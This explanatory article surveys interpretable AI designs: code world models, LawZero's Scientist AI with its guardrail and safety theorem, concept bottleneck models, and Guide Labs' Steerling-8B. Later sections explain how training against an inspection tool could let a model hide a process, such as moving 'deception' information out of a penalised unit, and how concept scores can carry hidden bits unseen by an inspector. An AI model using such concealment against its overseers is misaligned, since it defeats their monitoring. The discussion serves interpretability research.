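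More recent work applies the same idea to world models, which predict what will happen next in an environment. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave a language model the rules of a game in English along with records of play. The model wrote a Python program that lists the legal moves, updates the position after each move and decides when the game is over. The researchers tested the program against the records, and the language model revised it where its output differed from them. A standard search algorithm then used the program to look ahead and choose moves. In nine of ten games, this system matched or beat the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro when Gemini chose its moves directly.

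A program written this way is easy to correct. If it allows an illegal move, someone can find and change the faulty line, which affects only what that line controls. The language model that wrote the program remains opaque, but it is not used once the game begins. In Guide Labs' terms, the code satisfies nativeness because what an inspector reads is what produces the prediction.

Board games have fixed rules and tidy positions. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) took on something messier in *PoE-World*, which models the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. One long program for a whole game is hard to write and harder to fix, so a language model writes many small ones instead. Each covers one regularity, such as how a ball moves or what happens when it hits a paddle. The system gives every small program a weight, which it fits to recorded play, and combines their predictions by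 multiplication:

P(next) ∝ P₁(next)^w₁ × P₂(next)^w₂ × …

As an invented example, suppose a ball is moving right and has just touched a paddle. A "keep going" program gives a 90% chance that the ball goes right and 10% that it goes left. A "bounce" program gives 10% for right and 90% for left. If their weights, used as exponents, are 1 and 2, the product for right is 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009, and for left it is 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 10% and 90%, so the ball probably bounces. Away from the paddle, the "bounce" program gives 50% to each direction, which cancels out, so the forecast is that of the "keep going" program.

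A reader can inspect each small program in *PoE-World* and its learned weight. When many programs act on the same object, though, the reader has to do the arithmetic to know which one determines the outcome. *PoE-World* also starts from a list of objects and their positions, so a separate component has to turn the pixels on the screen into "ball" and "paddle", much as the first stage of the bird classifier has to turn pixels into "red wing".

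### Sentences: assign a probability to each statement

Code suits games, where the rules are exact. Much of what people know is less exact, and they usually express it in sentences. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded in 2025 by the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, is developing Scientist AI, a system whose variables are sentences. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design and the mathematics.

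Each variable is a statement that is either true or false. The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the output is 0.05. A language model also produces probabilities, but they are for the next word and depend on what people tend to write.

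Labelled examples give the "red wing" unit its meaning, but nobody could label examples for every possible statement. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) explained that the sentence itself is supposed to supply the meaning instead. The Predictor should handle statements it has never seen because it has seen others made of the same words. A sentence inside the model may not keep its ordinary meaning, however, and Bengio named this separate problem as the part of the plan that might prove difficult.

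Before training, a process called contextualisation sorts the text into two kinds of record. Factual records hold direct measurements, program outputs and proven results. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a certain source said something at a certain time. The paper's example is a claim by the Flat Earth Society that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The record is true because it states only that this claim appeared in the society's FAQ in 2025. The system can also learn from text that is neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", because "Yoshua uttered Hello!" is either true or false.

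The boundary between factual records and communication acts is harder to draw than these examples suggest. The paper requires a factual record to come from a measurement, a computation or a proof, but its first example is "The Earth orbits the Sun", which astronomers concluded from many measurements and some argument. LawZero's summary counts "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as factual, while Bengio said in the talk that claims in scientific papers should count as communication acts. The paper lists requirements for the sorting but gives no algorithm, so someone still has to decide which conclusions to enter as facts.

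### How a hidden statement gets its probability

Most records will be communication acts, and the interesting question about a claim is usually whether it's true. So whenever somebody claims X, the design requires the system to consider "X is true" as one possible explanation for the claim. Nobody observes whether X is true, so the system has to treat it as a hidden variable and infer its probability.

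Suppose the hidden statement is "Red-winged blackbirds nested in the park this spring", and that its probability starts at 0.1. A birdwatcher's blog reports the nest. If the nest exists, there is a 60% chance that the blog would report it, and if not, only a 2% chance. (These numbers are invented.) Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.06 / 0.078 ≈ 0.77

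Now an account that posts random bird jokes also mentions the nest. If it is equally likely to mention a nest whether or not there is one, the probability stays at 0.77. Both reports certainly happened, but only the first is evidence about the birds. If the system had trained on the bare sentence "Red-winged blackbirds nested in the park", it could not have recorded this difference.

The posterior is the result of applying Bayes' rule to all the training records at once. Nobody can compute it exactly for so many statements, so the Predictor learns to approximate it. Training is meant to drive a loss towards zero, and the loss is zero only when the Predictor gives the posterior probability for every question in a very large set.

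For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer suggests hidden statements that might matter. Asked whether the nest will fail, it might propose "A cat hunts in the park". The Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.4, and it gives nest failure a probability of 0.7 if there is a cat and 0.2 if there isn't. The overall probability of nest failure is then 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40. The full system would sample many such sets of statements and average the answers. If the Predictor's direct answer is 0.55, a loss that penalises inconsistency reduces the difference between the two estimates.

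An inspector can read the statement about the cat, its probability and its effect on the answer, and can dispute any of them. This is a much better record than a list of activations, but it exists only when the system uses the Explainer. When the Predictor answers directly, the inspector gets a number with no reasons.

### What the theorem proves

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents a safety case, and its main theorem concerns danger, not readability. The system is meant to have a guardrail that estimates how likely a specified harm is with and without an answer, and withholds the answer if it adds too much risk. The theorem covers the case where training produces a Predictor that underestimates harm so persistently that the guardrail fails.

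Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit. They sort all possible Predictors into bands with similar loss. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks are random, before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can raise that share within a band. The theorem states that, at every step of training:

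probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

The theorem holds because the dangerous share of each band after training is at most C × R, so the average over all bands can't be higher. If R is one in a million and C is 50, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in 20,000. If C is a million instead, the limit is 1, which any probability satisfies. The proof requires only that C be finite, so the theorem is reassuring only if separate arguments show that C and R are small.

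For R, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In one illustration, a mental-health chatbot can do severe damage to 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 0.01 to the power 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the number is so small because the illustration does. A network uses the same weights for every message, so one systematic error, such as treating a certain soothing tone as harmless, could cause thousands of the mistakes.

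The argument about C starts from a restriction on training: no training signal may depend on what happens after a prediction is released. This is meant to rule out Predictors that make their own predictions come true, like the footballer in LawZero's example who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly. Training would then not directly favour dangerous Predictors, though it might still favour them by accident. LawZero accepts that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice. It suggests that testers search for dangerous Predictors among networks with similar losses, which could show that R is too large but couldn't prove that it is small.

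The wider safety argument also assumes that nobody has chosen the training data to cause harm, and that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe enough. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse by people, or agents built on top of the Predictor.

The case for readable explanations depends more on a separate part of the paper, which deals with accuracy. It assumes that the best explanations of what people say will usually involve facts about the world, and that the trained Predictor will interpret sentences as people do. The paper supports both assumptions with informal arguments and proposes ways to test them, such as comparing the probability of "X is true" with that of "somebody wrote X", or checking that a statement keeps its probability after translation into another language.

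### Which parts are still neural networks?

The Predictor is a neural network, and the Explainer is a trained model that generates sentences. The probabilities 0.4 and 0.7 in the nest example would come out of layers of unnamed numbers, like the six in the second bird classifier. An inspector could see that the system gives the cat a probability of 0.4, but not how the network calculated it.

LawZero advertises "fully interpretable and auditable predictions" on its website, but the paper concedes that the network might hold beliefs that no sentence expresses. It also concedes that a hidden process in the network's weights could in principle produce sensible explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. The paper argues that such a process would either show up in the explanations or need the kind of coordinated error that the theorem makes unlikely, so the argument depends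 on the size of C and R.

The paper reports no experiments with a working Scientist AI. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to help train and evaluate the core components. A November 2026 article from Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*, says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

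## How does a neural network learn through a layer of named concepts?

People could read the sentences that go into LawZero's Predictor and the probabilities that come out, but not the layers in between. Another approach is to put named concepts in one of the network's layers. Koh and colleagues gave this approach its standard form in 2020 with the concept bottleneck model. The named bird classifier is a small example.

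### Two functions and two losses

A concept bottleneck model consists of two functions. One of them, g, turns an input x into a list of concept scores ĉ, and the other, f, turns those scores into an answer ŷ:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

In the bird example, g is the network that turns pixels into scores for "red wing" and "hooked beak", and f is the arithmetic that turns the two scores into a species. Since f never receives the pixels, the photograph can affect the answer only through these scores.

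Each training photograph needs labels for its species and its concepts, and each kind of label has its own loss. The concept loss measures how far the concept scores are from the annotators' labels, and the task loss measures how wrong the species prediction is. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using the two losses.

In independent training, g learns from photographs and annotators' concept labels, while f learns to name the species from those labels alone. Developers then connect the two. Because f was trained only on exact 0s and 1s, it may handle a score like 0.6 badly. In sequential training, developers avoid this mismatch by training g first, freezing it, and training f on g's scores. If g tends to give real hooked beaks a score of 0.6, f can learn that 0.6 is good evidence of a hawk.

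In joint training, both functions learn together by reducing a single total:

total loss = task loss + λ × concept loss

The developers choose λ, the weight given to the concept loss. Suppose a photograph shows a red-tailed hawk with its beak in shadow. The model scores "hooked beak" at 0.2 and "red wing" at 0.1, and gives the correct species a probability of 31%. A common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. This makes the task loss 1.17 and the concept loss 1.71, nearly all of it from the beak. If λ is 1, the total is 2.89, and the concept loss makes up more than half of it. If λ is 0.01, the total is 1.19 and the concept loss adds very little, so training can lower the total by using the "hooked beak" unit for any information that helps identify the species. If λ is 0, the concept loss has no effect on training and the model is an ordinary network.

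### Correcting one concept

In the same example, the most likely species is the crow, at 56%. A birdwatcher looks at the photograph, sees that the beak is hooked, and changes that score from 0.2 to 1. Nobody retrains anything. The program just runs f again:

| Species | Formula | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-winged blackbird | 4 × red wing − 2 × hooked beak | 0.0 | 13% | −1.6 | under 1% |
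| Red-tailed hawk | 5 × hooked beak − red wing | 0.9 | 31% | 4.9 | 98% |
| American crow | 2 − 3 × red wing − hooked beak | 1.5 | 56% | 0.7 | 1% |

How well a correction works depends partly on how f was trained. A score of 1 is an ordinary input for f after independent training, but after sequential training with a g that rarely goes above 0.6, it is outside f's usual training range and the result may overshoot.

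The correction also leaves every other concept unchanged. If the list included "talons", a person who corrected the beak would have to correct the talons separately, although the two nearly always occur together. Gao and colleagues describe a later variant that learns how concepts vary together instead of predicting each one separately. Such a model could automatically raise its prediction for "talons" when somebody corrects the beak.

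### Letting more information through

A strict bottleneck loses any information that the concept list leaves out. Suppose the bird classifier also has to recognise ravens. A raven's wedge-shaped tail may be obvious in the photograph, but neither concept records tails, so a crow and a raven with the same two scores must get the same answer. Annotators could add a concept for the tail, then another for each new pair of similar species. Strict bottlenecks often lose accuracy because of these missing concepts, so designers began to loosen them.

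Designers can add a side channel, a set of unnamed numbers z that f receives along with the concepts, so that ŷ = f(ĉ, z). The side channel can encode information the concepts leave out, such as the shape of the tail. But it can also encode the red wing, and then setting the "red wing" unit to zero may change ŷ very little, because f can get the same information from z. Designers therefore add training terms that encourage the model to rely on the concepts and to avoid duplicating their information in z.

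Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues took a different route in 2022 with concept embedding models, which give each concept a list of numbers instead of a single score. For "hooked beak", the model computes two lists from the photograph, one to use if the beak is hooked and one to use if it isn't. It then mixes them according to p, the probability that the beak is hooked:

embedding = p × (list if hooked) + (1 − p) × (list if not hooked)

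A birdwatcher can still correct p. But both lists come from the photograph and can include details unrelated to beaks, such as the tail, so the inspector can read p directly and has to guess what the lists represent.

### Concept bottlenecks for text

Sun and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2025. The concept lists could be short when the task was sorting text into categories. Guide Labs reports that Sun's team had ChatGPT define the concepts for collections of reviews and news stories. The news categories included world, sport, business and technology.

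Generating text is harder, because a concept such as "sport" isn't enough to determine whether the next word should be "goal" or "the". Sun and colleagues added an unnamed channel beside the concepts and used adversarial training to keep the concepts out of that channel. A second network learns to detect a concept such as "sport" from the unnamed channel, while the language model learns to make the detection fail. If this works, "sport" can reach the output only through its own unit. A better detector than the one used in training might still find traces of "sport" in the unnamed channel.

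In 2024, Ismail and colleagues built image generators with known and unknown concepts. Ismail later co-founded Guide Labs, which used a similar design for Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters.

### Atlas: 33,732 concepts for a trillion tokens

A general language model needs concepts for almost any subject, and labelled text to learn them from. Nobody could label more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) by hand, so Guide Labs built a pipeline called Atlas, in which other language models do most of the labelling.

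The team sampled 6.6 million documents and cut them into 44 million passages, most about 150 tokens long. Mistral-Small, an open language model, wrote 10 to 15 tags for each passage. The tags for a passage about the odds of finding a rare Pokémon included "gaming", "how-to" and "streaks". The team chose this model largely for its reliability, since formatting errors in 1% of the passages would have ruined nearly half a million.

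This produced about 14 million different tags. A program sorted them by meaning into 80,000 clusters. Mistral-Small then rated how coherent each cluster was, and about 17,000 failed. Guide Labs illustrates a bad cluster with "karrablast", "karol", "kadare" and "kalendar", which look alike but share no meaning. Mistral-Small gave each remaining cluster a name and a one-sentence description, and the team merged near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 concepts, including "Fire behavior and resistance" and "Careers in sales and support", along with about 80 for tone and 38 for references to demographic groups. A smaller model then learned to assign these concepts to new text and labelled about 11 billion passages.

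The labels are rough. A language model acting as judge rated how clearly each assigned concept was present in its passage, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 3 means "moderately present". Concepts that came directly from the original tags averaged 3.50. Those assigned by the smaller model, which produced the labels for Steerling-8B's training, averaged 2.94. Guide Labs counts a 2 (a weak or tangential connection) as a success. People who rated a small sample of the original tags and concepts gave scores about 0.4 higher than the judge.

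Guide Labs also tested the names with human annotators. Nine annotators saw lists of the words most typical of passages with a given concept, without its name. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and called 17% incoherent. In a second round, covering 34 concepts, annotators rated possible names without knowing who had written them. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators and 2.72 for names of similar but wrong concepts. Mistral-Small had some advantage, because it had worked from the tags while the people had only the word lists. The ratings are still decent evidence that the names fit the labelled text, but the test did not cover whether Steerling-8B's units fit the names.

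### Three channels before the output

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order, instead of writing one token after another. For each blank, its transformer produces a list of 4,096 numbers, h. Guide Labs put a concept module between the transformer and the output head, which calculates a logit for every possible token. An ordinary language model would pass h straight to the output head.

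The module gives each of the 33,732 known concepts a score between 0 and 1 and multiplies the score by the concept's embedding, a learned list of 4,096 numbers. Adding up the results gives the known channel. The unknown channel works the same way with 101,196 further units that have no labels. The residual is whatever remains:

residual = h − known − unknown

The module then adds the three channels together and sends the sum to the output head. The earlier "goal" example fits this scheme if we shrink h to two numbers, (2.5, 1), and let the output head's weights for "goal" be (2, 1). (Excitement and formal tone cancelled out, so they are missing here.)

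| Channel | Calculation | Result | Contribution to "goal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: sports | 0.8 × (2.5, 0) | (2, 0) | 4 |
| Unknown: unit 17 | 0.5 × (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Residual | (2.5, 1) − (2, 0) − (0, 1) | (0.5, 0) | 1 |
| Sum | | (2.5, 1) | 6 |

The sum is exactly the original h. A diagram of Steerling-8B in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) shows the same result in two steps, first removing the concept information from h and then adding it back.

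Guide Labs originally planned a stricter module with no residual, so that h could reach the output only through concepts (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*). The released model has a residual to improve predictions. The residual is larger than it might be because, to save memory, Guide Labs builds the embeddings of all unknown concepts from 256 shared patterns instead of storing each one separately. The unknown channel can therefore vary in only 256 of the 4,096 dimensions. In a smaller test model, sharing patterns reduced the concepts' share of a prediction from about 90% to about 80%.

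In the finished Steerling-8B, the residual carries 12.4% of an average prediction. The known and unknown channels together carry the other 87.6%, which is the coverage figure given earlier. Guide Labs calls the residual a "small correction term" in its notes to the software package. The model's weights are public, though its training code is not, so outsiders could measure how the 87.6% divides between the two concept channels.

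### Training the channels

Guide Labs trained the model with four losses at once. The main one measures how well it fills in the blanks.

The concept loss has to deal with an awkward feature of the Atlas labels, which record that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not where. The program therefore combines the concept's scores s₁ to sₙ at all the blanks in the passage:

P(concept in passage) = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₙ)

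If "shopping" scores 0.9 at one blank and 0.1 and 0.2 at two others, the result is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.93. One clear detection is enough for a high result, but so are many faint ones, since 75 blanks with a score of 0.04 each give 0.95. The finished model uses only the 32 highest-scoring known concepts and the 128 highest-scoring unknown ones at each position, which removes some of these faint scores.

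The other two losses shape the unknown channel. A reconstruction loss trains it to reproduce whatever the correct known concepts leave unexplained, which keeps the residual small. An independence loss penalises the unknown channel for varying with the known channel, but this loss detects only linear relationships. Training also randomly blanks out part of the residual so that the model doesn't depend on it.

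Early in training, the concept scores are close to useless, so Guide Labs starts by feeding the Atlas labels forward in their place, much like independent training, and then reduces this to half the time. In a later stage, called mid-training, it phases the labels out, which makes the process more like joint training. In tests on a smaller model, the team tried phasing the labels out early, and a language model rated how well the tokens that each known concept made more likely matched the concept's name. The average was about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when the labels stayed in use half the time. Steerling-8B scores 3.77. The smaller model predicted text equally well either way, so ordinary benchmarks would not have shown that the concepts had drifted from their names.

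### Naming the unknown concepts

Three-quarters of Steerling-8B's concepts have no name when training ends. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) explains how they are named afterwards. A program multiplies a concept's embedding by the output head's weights and lists the tokens whose logits the concept raises most. If these tokens share a theme, the concept gets a matching label. The team found concepts for British spelling, for "you" in six languages, for numbers written as words, and for broken Unicode characters.

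This is post-hoc interpretability, applied to a model designed to be readable. The design does make it easier, since Guide Labs found no clear pattern in the tokens when it ran the same procedure on random neuron directions from three other open models. On a coherence measure calculated from the model's own numbers, most unknown concepts scored between 0.20 and 0.30, and most known ones between 0.35 and 0.45. But a language model that looked at the top tokens and labels rated the two groups about equally crisp.

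A name chosen this way describes the tokens a unit favours but not the texts that activate it. A unit that makes "colour" and "honour" more likely might respond to British authors, to formal writing, or to an earlier "favour" in the same paragraph. Finding out would require checking which passages activate it.

### Tracing and steering an answer

In an example from Guide Labs, somebody asks Steerling-8B, "Should I put all my savings into one stock?" and the model answers with a numbered list about risk and diversification. For one part of the answer, Guide Labs calculates each concept's contribution by adding up its contributions to the logits of all the tokens in that part. "Risk and Danger" contributes the most, 0.017, followed by "Investing and Capital Markets" at 0.011. Concepts for speculative trading, small numbers and addressing the reader as "you" contribute less than 0.01 each. The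 concept for small numbers presumably appears because the list is numbered.

The inspector can also see which words of the question affected the answer. To measure this, the program moves a word's embedding in small steps from that of a blank to its real value and adds up the effect on the output. A blank is a sensible starting point because the model has seen many of them. A third display shows training passages that resemble the answer, though Guide Labs says they didn't necessarily cause it.

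Steering uses the same embeddings. The program scales a concept's embedding to a chosen strength and adds it to the transformer's internal values at every blank, from a certain layer onwards. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) starts with the prompt "Things to know before you start: 1." Without steering, the model writes about installing a game on a Mac. Nguyen steers it towards five other subjects without changing the prompt.

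Removing a concept is harder than adding one. The concept for publishing raises the logits of "ISBN" and "Penguin", but it also lowers those of "problem" and "breakpoints". Subtracting it therefore makes the model more likely to write about breakpoints, even where they are irrelevant. Guide Labs avoids this by lowering only the logits that the concept would have raised. Some interference between concepts is unavoidable, since almost 135,000 embeddings can't all point in independent directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

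Guide Labs tested steering towards a concept by having a language model rate the resulting texts from 0 to 2, once for how strongly they expressed the concept and once for quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, so it is low if either one is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
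| Before mid-training, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Before mid-training, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After mid-training, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Describing the concept in the prompt gave a better combined score than steering, which expressed the concept more strongly but damaged the text. Mid-training raised steering's score enough to close most of the gap, but Guide Labs gives no new score for prompting, which may also have improved.

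Part of mid-training prepared the model to be steered. The team injected concepts and used two extra losses, one to make the matching unit switch on and one to make words typical of the concept more likely. In a shorter experiment that isolated this training, the concept score barely moved, from 1.21 to 1.24, while quality rose from 0.99 to 1.14. The training seems to have helped mainly by improving the model's writing during steering.

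### Do the concepts drive the output?

A LessWrong post titled *Steerling-8B*, by the user simulus, objects to training units to be readable. It calls Guide Labs' concept loss an obvious example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model against the same tool used to inspect it. A model trained this way may learn to produce the readings its developers want while the process they hoped to observe continues elsewhere. The post suggests that Steerling-8B might look interpretable while its concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

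This can't be literally true of the model's last step, where removing "sports" lowers the logit for "goal" by exactly the predicted amount. There is also some evidence that the model's predictions don't depend entirely on the residual. *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' post announcing the model, reports that removing the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmark tasks.

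But concepts can contribute to a word's logit without making that word more likely, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose the concepts add 5 to the logits of both "goal" and "train", while the residual adds 1 to "goal" and subtracts 1 from "train". The concepts have 83% coverage for both words but do nothing to separate them. The residual alone makes "goal" the likelier word, at 88%. A coverage score can't rule this out, though the test without the residual suggests that it isn't Steerling-8B's usual situation, at least on those tasks.

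A bigger gap lies in the transformer, which computes h before the module receives it. The three channels add up to h however good or bad the concepts are, so the decomposition doesn't explain why the transformer produced that h. The transformer may have recognised a sports story and therefore favoured "goal". Or it may have favoured "goal" for some other reason, such as a memorised phrase, and the "sports" unit then responded to the upcoming word. The concept loss can be low in either case, because it measures only how well the unit's scores match the passage's labels.

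Experiments on the earlier layers could help to tell these cases apart. Steering is one such experiment, and it does change the text. But Guide Labs trained the model to respond to exactly this kind of injection, so the results after mid-training show that a concept can drive the output when someone injects it, and are weaker evidence about what happens when no one does. The results from before mid-training are more informative here, but they were mixed, since about a third of the less common concepts never switched on.

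The worry about forbidden techniques is strongest where a model can lower its loss by hiding something. Steerling-8B's concept loss doesn't reward hiding, because it penalises mismatches between a unit's activation and its label, not activation itself. That could change if developers adopt Guide Labs' suggestion for future work, which is to reward models according to which concepts they use to reach a decision. Suppose developers penalised every activation of a unit called "deception". Training could bring the unit's activation to zero either by making the model more honest or by moving the same information into the unknown concepts and the residual, so the activation alone wouldn't show which had happened.

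## Does a unit's name tell you what the unit does?

People complained about misleading names in AI programs long before Guide Labs named 33,732 units. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, objected to programmers who called parts of their programs UNDERSTAND or GOAL. Programmers who name a program's main loop UNDERSTAND have assumed what they needed to show, and will probably mislead themselves first. *wishful mnemonics* (2023), a page of research notes, describes McDermott's remedy, which is to call the loop G0034 and then try to convince people that it does some part of understanding. According to Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, such names were one of three mistakes the essay discussed, and McDermott admitted to making them too.

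### Random strings for "rain" and "sprinkler"

Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, applied much the same test to causal diagrams. These are networks of labelled nodes and arrows, associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and many people consider them about as readable as a model can get. In the standard example, the season affects how often it rains and how often the sprinkler runs, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. Wentworth points out that the same diagram, with the same mathematics, could describe how somebody sleeps. The labels could also be random strings, and the program would still give the same answers:

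| Place in the diagram | Pavement version | Sleep version | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affects the next two | Season | Season | qex |
| Affects the fourth | Sprinkler | Room temperature | blo |
| Affects the fourth | Rain | Exercise | tev |
| Affects the fifth | Wet pavement | Sleep quality | ruk |
| Affects nothing else | Slippery pavement | Next day's productivity | wim |

Someone who sees only the last column can still tell that forcing "ruk" to a new value may change "wim" and will not change "tev", whatever the strings stand for. But nothing in the diagram connects "tev" with rain. "Blo" and "tev" occupy matching positions, so only their probabilities could distinguish them.

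Wentworth sees interpretability as the problem of connecting a model's symbols to things in the world. Researchers would be delighted to find a neuron that reliably responds to trees. To do the equivalent for a causal diagram, they would have to ignore the label "tree" on a node and work out what the node tracks, and Wentworth thinks they are no better at this than at interpreting neurons. The label could even be worse than having no label, because it can tempt people to think they understand the node.

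Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, agreed with the main point in a comment but thought the title went too far. Suppose deep learning needs N unlabelled parameters to solve a problem and a probabilistic program needs only M. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the program is easier to interpret. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, a person can't really interpret either. Byrnes suggested a weaker title, that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too", and expected that they would be if anyone scaled them up to general intelligence.

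Another commenter distinguished what they called white-boxing, seeing how a model's parts interact to produce an output, from grounding, knowing what the parts refer to. Replacing the labels with random strings removes the grounding but leaves the white-boxing intact. This distinction seems to settle most of the disagreement. Wentworth is right that a label by itself provides no grounding, and the critics are right that a five-node diagram is easier to follow than a large network. Small size also helps with grounding, because a person could check five nodes against the weather within a few weeks, but checking 33,732 units that way would be impractical.

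Someone else objected that engineers ground the symbols by deciding what each one stands for and writing the code that connects it to the input. Wentworth replied that variables in ordinary software can also stop matching their names, and that many common bugs are examples of this. A variable called "temperature_celsius" could start holding Fahrenheit values after somebody replaces a sensor. Wentworth conceded that the problem is much more severe in systems that build their own structure from data than in other systems of the same size.

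### What labelled data adds

Concept bottleneck models learn their units from data, but they are also trained on annotators' labels for each concept. Swapping the names "red wing" and "hooked beak" in a finished bird classifier doesn't change how it works. But if somebody swapped the two headings in the annotators' spreadsheet before training, the unit called "red wing" would learn to respond to hooked beaks. The name therefore affects what the unit learns, which wasn't true of "rain" in the causal diagram. Anyone can also test whether the name fits by comparing the unit's scores with the annotators' labels on photographs the model hasn't seen.

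A high score on that test doesn't show that a unit detects the feature it is named after. Koh and colleagues' version of the standard bird dataset gives every training photograph of a species the same concept labels. A red-winged blackbird is therefore labeled as having a red wing even when the wing faces away from the camera. With these labels, a unit can score well by responding to cues to the species, as Saralajew and colleagues described for curved beaks.

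*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affected a unit's value, to look for the problem. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened even with independent training, where the concept units learn from the labels alone. The researchers suspected that existing saliency methods might not suit these models, so the maps are weak evidence by themselves. But they fit what one would expect from labels that never vary within a species.

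### How a score hides a bit

A unit can also respond to the right thing and carry something extra. Take the crow and the raven, which the two-concept bird classifier couldn't distinguish. Add a concept, "black feathers", that annotators mark as present in both birds. In principle this is no help at all. But the unit gives a score between 0 and 1, and joint training can teach it to give crows 0.83 and ravens 0.87. An inspector reads both scores as "black feathers: yes", which is correct. The second stage of the model only has to magnify the difference (the numbers are invented):

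| Photograph | "Black feathers" | Raven's logit minus crow's: 100 × (score − 0.85) | Probability of raven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | 0.83 | −2 | 12% |
| Raven | 0.87 | 2 | 88% |
| Either bird, after a correction to 1 | 1.00 | 15 | almost 100% |

The score now carries one hidden bit, the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question unrelated to black feathers. Eight concepts with one hidden bit each could identify any of the dataset's 200 species, since 2⁸ is 256. As the last row shows, if a birdwatcher raises the score to 1 because the feathers are plainly black, the model labels every crow a raven.

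Training strongly favors this hidden code. If both birds scored 0.87, the concept loss would be 0.139. The code raises the average concept loss to 0.163 but lowers the task loss from 0.693, the loss for a coin toss, to 0.127. This reduces the total loss unless λ, the weight on the concept loss, is above about 24. Even then, the network could use scores of 0.869 and 0.871 and magnify the difference twenty times more, with almost no increase in concept loss. Noise and the difficulty of learning such large weights presumably limit this in practice.

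*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* found the effect in knee X-rays, where the task is to grade the severity of arthritis from ten clinical concepts. The researchers trained models with one concept each and compared each model with a predictor that used the true label for the same concept. For the tenth concept, the predictor using the true label had a typical error of 0.80 in the grade. The jointly trained model, whose single unit was supposed to represent only that concept, had an error of 0.44. A jointly trained model with all ten concepts did hardly any better, at 0.42, so the single unit must have carried nearly as much information about the grade as the ten units together.

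Models trained sequentially stayed much closer to the true label, with an error of 0.75 for the same concept. But in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that training the concept units before they have any contact with the task isn't enough to solve the problem. They trained two units, "is 4" and "is 5", on images of handwritten digits, froze them, and trained a second network to predict from the two scores whether a digit was odd or even. Because they had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, both correct concept labels were always "no". The second network should therefore have been guessing, but it was right 69% of the time.

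This happens because a score measures how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Some digits look more like a 4 than others do, so the scores preserve part of the layout of the data. Mahinpei and colleagues found that an image's position along the direction in which the images vary most is enough on its own to classify the digit as odd or even with 86% accuracy. The "is 4" score correlates with that position at −0.72. This is a cleaner demonstration than the X-rays because nothing in the unit's training rewarded encoding parity.

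Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, reduced the effect to four clusters of points. The concept is whether a cluster is in the upper or the lower half of a graph, and the researchers arranged the classes so that knowing the half doesn't help:

| Height of the cluster | True concept (upper half?) | Approximate score | Class |
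|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | No | 0.12 | A |
| −1 | No | 0.27 | B |
| 1 | Yes | 0.73 | A |
| 2 | Yes | 0.88 | B |

The scores come from applying the usual S-shaped function to the heights. The answers "no" and "yes" each cover one cluster of each class, but the scores separate all four clusters. In the experiment, a classifier with the graded scores was right 86% of the time, and 50% of the time after the researchers rounded the scores to 0 or 1.

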